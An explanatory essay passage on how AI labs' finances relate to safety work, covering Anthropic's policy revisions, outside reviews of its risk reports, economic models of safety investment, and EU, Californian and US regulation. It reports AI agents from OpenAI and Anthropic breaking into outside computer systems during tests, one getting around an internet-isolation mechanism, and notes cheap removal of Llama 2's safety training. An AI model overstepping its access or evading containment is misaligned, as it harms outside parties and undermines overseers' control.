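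The policy now relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report, which gets outside review in certain circumstances. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complains that no hard commitments remain, only "soft commits and aspirational goals". It also questions why Anthropic would ever forgo outside review, since the reports aren't timed to model releases and can't stop them.

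Anthropic has continued to revise the rules. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules on redaction and review. Mowshowitz expects any frontier lab to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he would prefer them to honor the thresholds even when that seems unnecessary, because people hurrying toward a release will find reasons to make exceptions.

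*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* connects the changes in Anthropic's policy to the company's rising valuation. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic removed the pause commitment the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

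The sequence is suggestive, but Anthropic's valuation rose throughout this period, so a stricter policy would also have coincided with a higher valuation. Anthropic was still losing money in February 2026, when it gave up a promise to pause. It announced its six-week delay in training that November, after its first operating profit and its stock offering. This fits the argument that money makes waiting easier.

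### Whether the work provides assurance

A lab can spend heavily on testing and monitoring and still not know whether its models are safe. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best outside evidence of this problem at a well-funded lab.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report was longer, at 186 pages, and raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

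Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment of misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

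The review did not examine Anthropic's budget, so it can't show that the company spent too little. But it undermines the assumption that low risk results from high spending. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much harm, that protection will weaken as models become more capable, and safety work will have to make up for the loss.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their text, although it made no redactions.

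Anthropic's search of its test records that summer gives a better idea of what money can buy. The company looked for every case in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to run without an internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found three incidents. In August the company discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

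Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A lab short of compute might not have been able to search so many transcripts.

But the money was useful only after people had a reason to look. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice the first three incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth, which the company found in transcripts while gathering material to share with METR. Outside scrutiny led to that discovery at little cost to Anthropic.

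METR later received far more access, for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low. But it concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information might slow the race, and it also protects Anthropic's lead. As a lab's research methods become more valuable, it can publish less evidence about its safety without helping its rivals.

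### Richer and poorer developers

The AI Safety Index offers a rough way to compare labs. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The table compares each company's finances with its score in the December 2025 edition, in which an A is worth about 4 points.

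| Company | Score | Finances in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | Lost money on revenue of $4.6 billion |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | Spent $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | Parent company's operations brought in $165 billion of cash |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | Reportedly spent about $1 billion a month |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | Small and losing money |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | Operations brought in $116 billion of cash |
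| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | Published no accounts |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | Part of a large, profitable group |

Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest scores, though both were losing money. Google had the most cash and came third, while Meta scored about the same as Z.ai, a Chinese lab with a tiny fraction of its resources. The top three still had more access to money than most of the others, since investors had given Anthropic and OpenAI a great deal. But Meta's score indicates that wealth alone doesn't lead a company to make safety a priority.

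Part of a company's score on the Index comes from publishing documents, which isn't the same as having safe models. None of the companies scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten humanity's existence. Graders can also disagree about the same company. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic's score on the Index rose from 2.64 to 2.67, while SaferAI lowered its rating of Anthropic.

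Some safety measures don't need a rich developer. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model scored 9.5 percentage points lower on a hacking test than it would otherwise have scored. The previous model had scored only 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the potential improvement.

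The main drawback was a less capable product, since network defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Filtering itself can take little compute. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a small model's training data, using less than 1 percent of the model's training compute. The method especially suits open-weight developers, because users can't easily restore knowledge that the model never acquired.

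### Why so few companies can't settle the question

With only eight companies, a correlation between wealth and safety would have to exceed about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match, for a standard statistical test to distinguish it from chance. Even a strong correlation would not show that wealth caused the safety work. Businesses may prefer a lab with a reputation for safety, so safety could increase profit. Founders who worry about AI risk may attract both careful researchers and wealthy investors. Labs with more money also tend to have more capable models, which need more safety work and get more attention from governments.

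Following one company over time doesn't solve the problem, because many things change at once. Between Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment and its decision to delay training, its finances improved greatly. But its models also became more capable, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic discovered its own incidents. Any of these could explain the delay. OpenAI also paused training that year, though it wasn't making a profit.

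A better test would use an unexpected change in a lab's finances unrelated to safety, such as a sudden rise in chip prices. If the lab published the figures, researchers could compare the staff and compute it devoted to safety before and after the change.

### Why a model provider may spend too little

A theoretical model can isolate one cause when the data can't. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a lab that supplies an AI model to several competing companies. In the paper's example, the companies are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The lab loses nothing directly, but agencies will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

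The decisions happen in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the lab over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to pay for, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and the market determines their prices.

At each stage, everyone tries to maximize profit and anticipates what will happen next. The lab's training helps all the agencies, while each agency's training helps only itself. If the lab trains on *n* examples and an agency adds *k*, the agency's effective amount of safety data is

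*k* + *n*^*ρ*,

where *ρ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the lab's general examples transfer to the agency's work. More data always reduces accidents, but each addition helps less than the one before. Every agency therefore has a target and buys only enough data to make up what the lab has not provided.

Suppose ten agencies each have a target of 30. An example costs the lab $1 and an agency $4, and *ρ* is one half, so the lab's contribution is the square root of *n*. If the lab trains on 100 examples, they are worth 10 to each agency, which adds 20 of its own. If the lab trains on 400, they are worth 20, and each agency adds only 10.

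The 300 additional examples would cost the lab $300 and save the agencies $400 in total. But the lab has already spent the money by the time it negotiates fees. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a fixed subscription, it recovers half the saving, or $200, and ends up $100 worse off. It therefore stops at 100 examples. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the lab for more, but each negotiates separately and would benefit from the extra training whether or not it contributed.

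In this example the lab's underinvestment wastes $100 without making the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. The products become less safe when the agencies do no safety training themselves. Suppose the ten agencies offer moderately similar services (Tsoy's measure of similarity is 0.5, where 1 means identical), and doubling the effective amount of data halves the cost of accidents. The lab would then use about two-thirds of the safety data that would be best for the businesses and their customers together. Tsoy's measure of what is best leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the real shortfall could be larger.

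A lab with more bargaining power invests more in safety, which supports the argument that profitable labs can be safer. In the first example, a lab with a quarter of the bargaining power would train on 25 examples, and one with three-quarters would train on 225. Labs also invest less when they charge per token than when they sell subscriptions, because a per-token charge discourages agencies from using the model and so reduces what the lab earns from making it safer.

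But safety and profit can move in opposite directions. If a government raises the fines for accidents, the lab and the agencies invest more in safety and earn less. Competition among the agencies can raise or lower their safety spending. It gives each agency an extra reason to reduce accidents, because fewer accidents mean lower costs, which let it take sales from the others. The agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. But more competitors also leave each agency with less profit to protect, which can reduce what it spends on safety.

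The model covers only errors that become steadily less common with more training data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, where most of the harm would fall on people other than the lab's customers. The model also has only one lab, so it leaves out the race between labs, which may use safety improvements to move faster.

### When an application company runs out of money

The travel agencies in Tsoy's model can always afford to invest in safety. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, declared bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, and it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

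The company could then sell its users' conversations. A company in bankruptcy has to raise as much money as it can for its creditors, and private conversations may be among its most valuable assets. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. In early December, a buyer won the company's platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, about 3 percent of the earlier valuation. The sale still needs court approval.

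Character.AI says that the service will continue and that users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. A different company will therefore hold the conversations of adults who confided in the chatbot. US law provides some protection. If a sale of personal data would break the seller's privacy policy, the court must appoint an ombudsman and hold a hearing before approving it. The courts and the attorneys general provide that protection, and it doesn't depend on the company having money for a safety team.

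Running out of money also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm, because the company can't lose more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $32 million could spend $10 million to reduce the chance of a $200 million court judgment by 10 percentage points. This would prevent $20 million of expected harm but save the company at most $3.2 million, so the company would have no financial reason to do it. Bankruptcy also halts most lawsuits against the company, and the people suing usually have to share whatever is left with other creditors.

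A lack of money doesn't explain how the harm at Character.AI began. The best-known lawsuit concerns a 14-year-old boy from Florida who died in February 2024, less than a year after investors valued the company at $1 billion. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations in November 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators, while it still had a business to protect.

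## Which companies regulators must reach

A rule reduces harm only if it applies to a company that can prevent the harm, can afford to comply and is within the regulator's reach. When labs keep most of the profit, one company often meets all three conditions. If most of the profit goes to other companies, the lab that trains a dangerous model may be poor or in another country, while the companies with money control only the chips or the finished product.

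### Control, money and legal reach

| Division of profits | Who can prevent harm | Who can pay | Whom regulators can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few rich labs | The labs, both before release and in their own products | The labs | The labs, unless too many customers depend on them |
| Many thin-margin labs | Each lab, but only for its own models | Chipmakers, cloud companies and investors | Domestic labs and their chip and cloud suppliers |
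| Integrated technology companies | The same company at every layer | The parent company | The parent company |
| Application companies using open-weight models | The developer before release, then each application company for its own product | Successful application companies and distribution owners | Domestic companies, but not everyone who downloads the model |

An industry of a few rich labs would be the easiest to supervise. A regulator could put a permanent team in each lab and charge the lab for it. If a team cost $20 million a year, the fee would be 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 20 percent of revenue for a lab that takes in $100 million a year.

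Many labs with thin margins would need more teams and have less money to pay for them, but a government could fund the teams with a small levy on AI chips instead of charging the labs. Fifteen teams would cost $300 million a year, about 0.1 percent of Nvidia's annual operating income at its latest quarterly rate.

Chip and cloud companies can also help enforce rules, because the labs rent most of their hardware. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend attaching basic safety and security conditions to government approvals for AI infrastructure. A cloud company can see that a customer has used 100,000 chips for three months, and it can cut off that customer's access. But it can't tell from the chip usage whether the resulting model would help someone make a weapon. The cloud company may also have invested in the customer or compete with it.

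An integrated company such as Google controls every layer and has large assets that a court can reach, but fewer outsiders check its work. Apple tests its Gemini-based models before putting them in Siri, but no separate company tests Gemini before Google adds it to its own search engine.

Open-weight models create the widest gap between the companies that can control misuse and the companies regulators can legally reach. An application company can filter what its own product does, but it can't stop others from running the same model without the filter. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A regulator that wants to prevent this kind of misuse has to reach the developer before it publishes the weights. US authorities could do that much more easily with Amazon's Ergo than with Moonshot's Kimi.

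### Rules for models, companies and uses

Lawmakers can make a rule depend on how much compute went into a model, how large the company is, or what someone uses the AI for.

Compute rules count the arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate for a language model is

*C* = 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and a regulator can check it against chip records. However, it doesn't measure danger directly. Better methods can produce a more capable model with less compute, and a finished model can solve harder problems if it spends longer on each answer.

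In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argue for regulating companies rather than individual models. They propose covering companies that meet a test such as high annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks they worry about come from how a company operates, including how well it protects its research secrets and how it uses AI internally. A rule about one finished model addresses these risks poorly, especially when a company keeps updating and combining its models. Financial regulators already supervise whole banks and insurers as well as the products they sell.

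A compute threshold and a spending threshold can cover different companies. Suppose Lab A spends $500 million a year and trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Lab B spends $5 billion and trains ten models that work together, each with 8 × 10²⁵. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ covers only Lab A, and a spending threshold of $1 billion covers only Lab B.

A spending rule spares small companies the paperwork, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage. Its main weakness is that training costs fall, so a company well below the threshold can eventually build what only the largest labs could a few years earlier, and it may publish the weights. A spending rule therefore works better against dangers that appear first at the frontier than against those that remain once many companies have caught up.

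Rules on AI use cover sensitive areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. They apply to application companies of any size, no matter who trained the model, and can take account of the setting, since a wrong answer matters more in a hospital than in a game. But they don't address a lab's training or security, and they place duties on many businesses that have little influence over the model.

The European and Californian rules for model developers use compute, and California adds a revenue test.

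| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations that can generate language, images or video | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow copyright law and summarize the training data | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | The same |
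| SB 53, frontier developers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | No civil penalty specific to this group |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and report on risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |

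### Europe's duties for providers and modifiers

The EU AI Act assigns separate duties to the company that provides a model and the company that builds a product on it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the model's provider keeps its duties when another company puts the model into a product for the EU market, and that other company is responsible for the product. A provider can avoid the model duties by explicitly excluding distribution in the EU. Under the guidelines, a company that brings the model into the EU anyway takes on those duties.

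This division suits closed models, because the lab knows how it trained the model and the application company knows its customers. It works less well for open-weight models that other companies modify. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third as much compute as the original training.

Few modifications come close to the threshold. The largest Llama 2 model took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train, so a modifier would have to use more than 2.8 × 10²³ to count as a provider. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, that would cost about $390,000. Undoing the same model's safety training cost less than $200. The threshold exempts thousands of companies that make harmless changes, but it also exempts the removal of safety training, the cheap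 change that matters most for misuse. Other laws can still punish a person who does harm with the modified model.

Releasing a model's weights does not exempt the most powerful models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that the Act's open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk, and that charging for commercial use also disqualifies a model. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk using criteria other than the 10²⁵ compute threshold, such as its number of parameters or the size of its training data. The designation could therefore cover an efficient model trained with less compute.

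The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A ban can keep a foreign lab from selling in Europe, but people who have already downloaded its model would still have their copies.

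Because the fine depends on revenue, it hurts companies with thin margins most. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would take 60 percent of a year's profit from a lab with a 5 percent margin, but less than 5 percent of the profit from a company with Nvidia's margin. If a lab loses money, its investors would in effect pay the fine. Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine based on the full year's revenue could exceed $1 billion.

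### California's revenue threshold

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

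The $500 million threshold includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so Amazon or SpaceX would face the stricter duties for a frontier model however little the model earned. An independent lab can reach the frontier before its revenue reaches the threshold. Anthropic was already one of the leading labs in 2024, when its revenue was below the threshold, and in 2025 its revenue was nine times the threshold. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a lab Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. A test based on research spending would cover such a lab sooner.

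The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The law may matter more because a large developer can now be penalized for breaking its own published framework. That gives a voluntary policy some legal force, but it may also encourage labs to promise less. Anthropic could still have replaced its commitment to pause with a weaker one, as long as it published the change.

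### How Washington used older powers

The US has no federal law on frontier models like the EU's, so in 2026 the government relied on voluntary agreements and on powers that Congress had created for other purposes. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it an important step but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases (CGTN, 2026).

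Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order allowed for government access up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes the Anthropic withdrawal, concludes that a licensing system now exists in practice.

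These events showed that the government could remove a leading lab's best models within days. But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. Congress wrote them to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. They set no general standard for how safe a model must be, so a lab can't easily prepare to meet the government's requirements.

In early August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle the rules, which resulted in another voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework. If only the largest labs know what the government expects, the process could protect their position as well as the public.

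The Federal Trade Commission instead used its authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

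This authority covers application companies as well as labs and has no compute threshold. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can put the company under a long-lasting order and seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. The approach works best when a company has misled or injured customers. It doesn't give the agency a general power to approve models in advance.

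### The White House Accord

The heads of five companies and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

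1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

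The structure resembles risk management at a large bank, where one group manages risks, others check its work and directors oversee them all. Here, however, no regulator oversees the directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no penalties or timetable. According to Mascellino, none of the four layers includes an explicit power to stop a release. Gan adds that audit results can remain secret.

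Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the six companies already did some of this. OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate its models from the internet, but the model behind the Hugging Face break-in got around it. The accord's second and third layers could help with failures like that if the checkers test the controls rather than just confirm that a company has them.

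*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Meta had earlier refused to sign the EU's code of practice for model providers, and it received a D in the AI Safety Index. An agreement that Meta was willing to draft may require little of the more careful labs, but it did secure a public commitment from a company that had rejected the EU code.

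The signatories do not cover the whole supply chain. Of the three largest cloud companies, only Google signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, though they attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it. AMD and Broadcom were on the guest list in Stanciuc (2026), *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*, but Nvidia was the only company to sign as a chip designer. Apple, which controls what AI can do on its phones, did not sign either.

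Chipmakers and Apple could argue that the accord concerns developers of frontier models. That argument is weaker for Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models as well as selling other companies' models. Amazon released Ergo's weights two months later without having promised an outside audit. But both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety information, so their absence from the accord doesn't mean they do no safety work.

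The promises could still become legally binding. The accord mentions that its steps might later become "laws or regulations", though *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls that passage vague. Even without a new law, the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that told customers about its outside audits but did not carry them out.

### Models that no customer sees

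Many rules take effect when a company releases a model or sells a product, so they may never apply to a lab's strongest model if the lab uses it only internally. For example, a framework that gives the government access to models 30 days before release provides no access to a model the lab doesn't plan to release.

A lab with large profits or a wealthy parent can keep its best model private and use it for research, while a lab with thin margins usually has to sell its best model to pay for the next one. A division of profits that makes labs easier to identify and fine could therefore make their most important models harder to observe.

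The EU is testing how far its AI Act applies to models before their release. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations after their agents broke into outside systems during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations into attacks on Hugging Face and three other companies could open in December. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

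The companies' position is easiest to defend for a model they never put on the market. The Act's explanatory text also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But an agent that breaks into another company's computers has affected people outside the lab, and the European Commission lists loss of control over a model among the systemic risks that providers must assess and reduce. If the research exemption prevails, the EU's strongest penalties won't apply to some of the most dangerous testing.

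SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But three months is a long time when labs release several models a year, and the companies write the assessments themselves. Gertz and Kilcrease want the federal government to require companies to disclose certain severe risks, particularly from models they use internally. Company-wide supervision of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan favor would also cover these models, because its duties apply whether or not a model is released.

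### Providers too important to discipline

Gertz and Kilcrease's worry about providers that are too big to fail applies to a monopoly at any layer. Regulators can threaten to suspend a model or a company, but the threat has little force if carrying it out would shut down hospitals, banks and government offices.

Suppose a lab's competitors together have enough spare capacity to serve 15 percent of the market. If the regulator suspends a lab that serves 20 percent of the market, 5 percent of the market loses service. If the lab serves 80 percent, 65 percent loses service, which is 13 times as much disruption for what may be the same offense.

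Accounting firms provide a precedent. After US prosecutors won a conviction against Arthur Andersen for obstruction of justice in 2002, the firm collapsed, leaving four large auditors instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. When KPMG admitted that year to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial. Many observers believed they did so partly because they feared leaving only three large auditors.

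A lab doesn't have to be profitable to become this important. OpenAI loses money, but its failure would hurt its suppliers, lenders and users. Regulators can reduce the problem by suspending a particular model and leaving the company's older ones available. The Commerce Department's action in June covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models. Regulators could also require hospitals and other essential services to keep a backup from another lab.

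When there are many providers, regulators can punish any one of them more easily but have more trouble overseeing them all. Gertz and Kilcrease mention that access to powerful AI is difficult to control. If each lab has a 2 percent chance of a serious lapse in a year, and the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one is about 6 percent with three labs and 26 percent with fifteen. A lapse at a small lab may do less damage because fewer people use its model. That advantage disappears if someone steals a highly capable model, since the thief can use it however few customers the lab had.

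Tsoy points to another limit on supervising thin-margin labs. In his model of an AI supplier, a minimum safety standard increases investment in safety, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. A regulator might accept the exit of a reckless lab, but if most labs exit, the survivors become harder to discipline.

### When antitrust law gets in the way

Safety agreements between labs raise antitrust problems when they restrict competition. US courts treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason.

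Most ordinary safety work is fairly easy to defend. Felstead lists joint testing, incident and near-miss reports, shared alignment methods, pooled computing for safety research and common standards. None of these requires labs to discuss prices or hold back a product. The risk grows if labs reveal release dates or customer plans to each other, which could help them avoid competing.

An agreement to pause is much closer to a limit on output, and its antitrust risk is greatest where it would do the most for safety. If three labs with most of the market agreed to cut capability research to 10 percent of their compute, customers would wait longer for better models. The same agreement among three tiny labs would hardly affect customers or slow the frontier.

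Good intentions are not a sufficient defense under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because the law assumes that competition serves the public, and held that only Congress could decide otherwise. An agreement to slow research can also be an offense. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by agreeing not to do so.

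A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement, so it doesn't face this antitrust problem. It is less clear whether a lab can legally offer to pause if others do, because the FTC has sometimes treated a public invitation to stop competing as an unfair practice. Those cases involved prices and customers rather than catastrophic risks, so they may be a poor guide. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024, but late that year the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

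The White House Accord raises the antitrust question again, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that US law already applies the more lenient rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting work. The accord's commitments are also easier to defend because they concern controls rather than speed. A standard that barred every lab from releasing a model until it passed a safety test would be harder to classify, because it would both improve the product and delay it.

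The government can remove most of the antitrust risk by imposing the limit itself. Labs that obey a law haven't made an agreement with one another, and companies are allowed to lobby together for such a law. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement, which gives companies that follow it a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. No one has tested whether the power could cover a slowdown in AI research, and such an agreement would not bind labs that declined to join.
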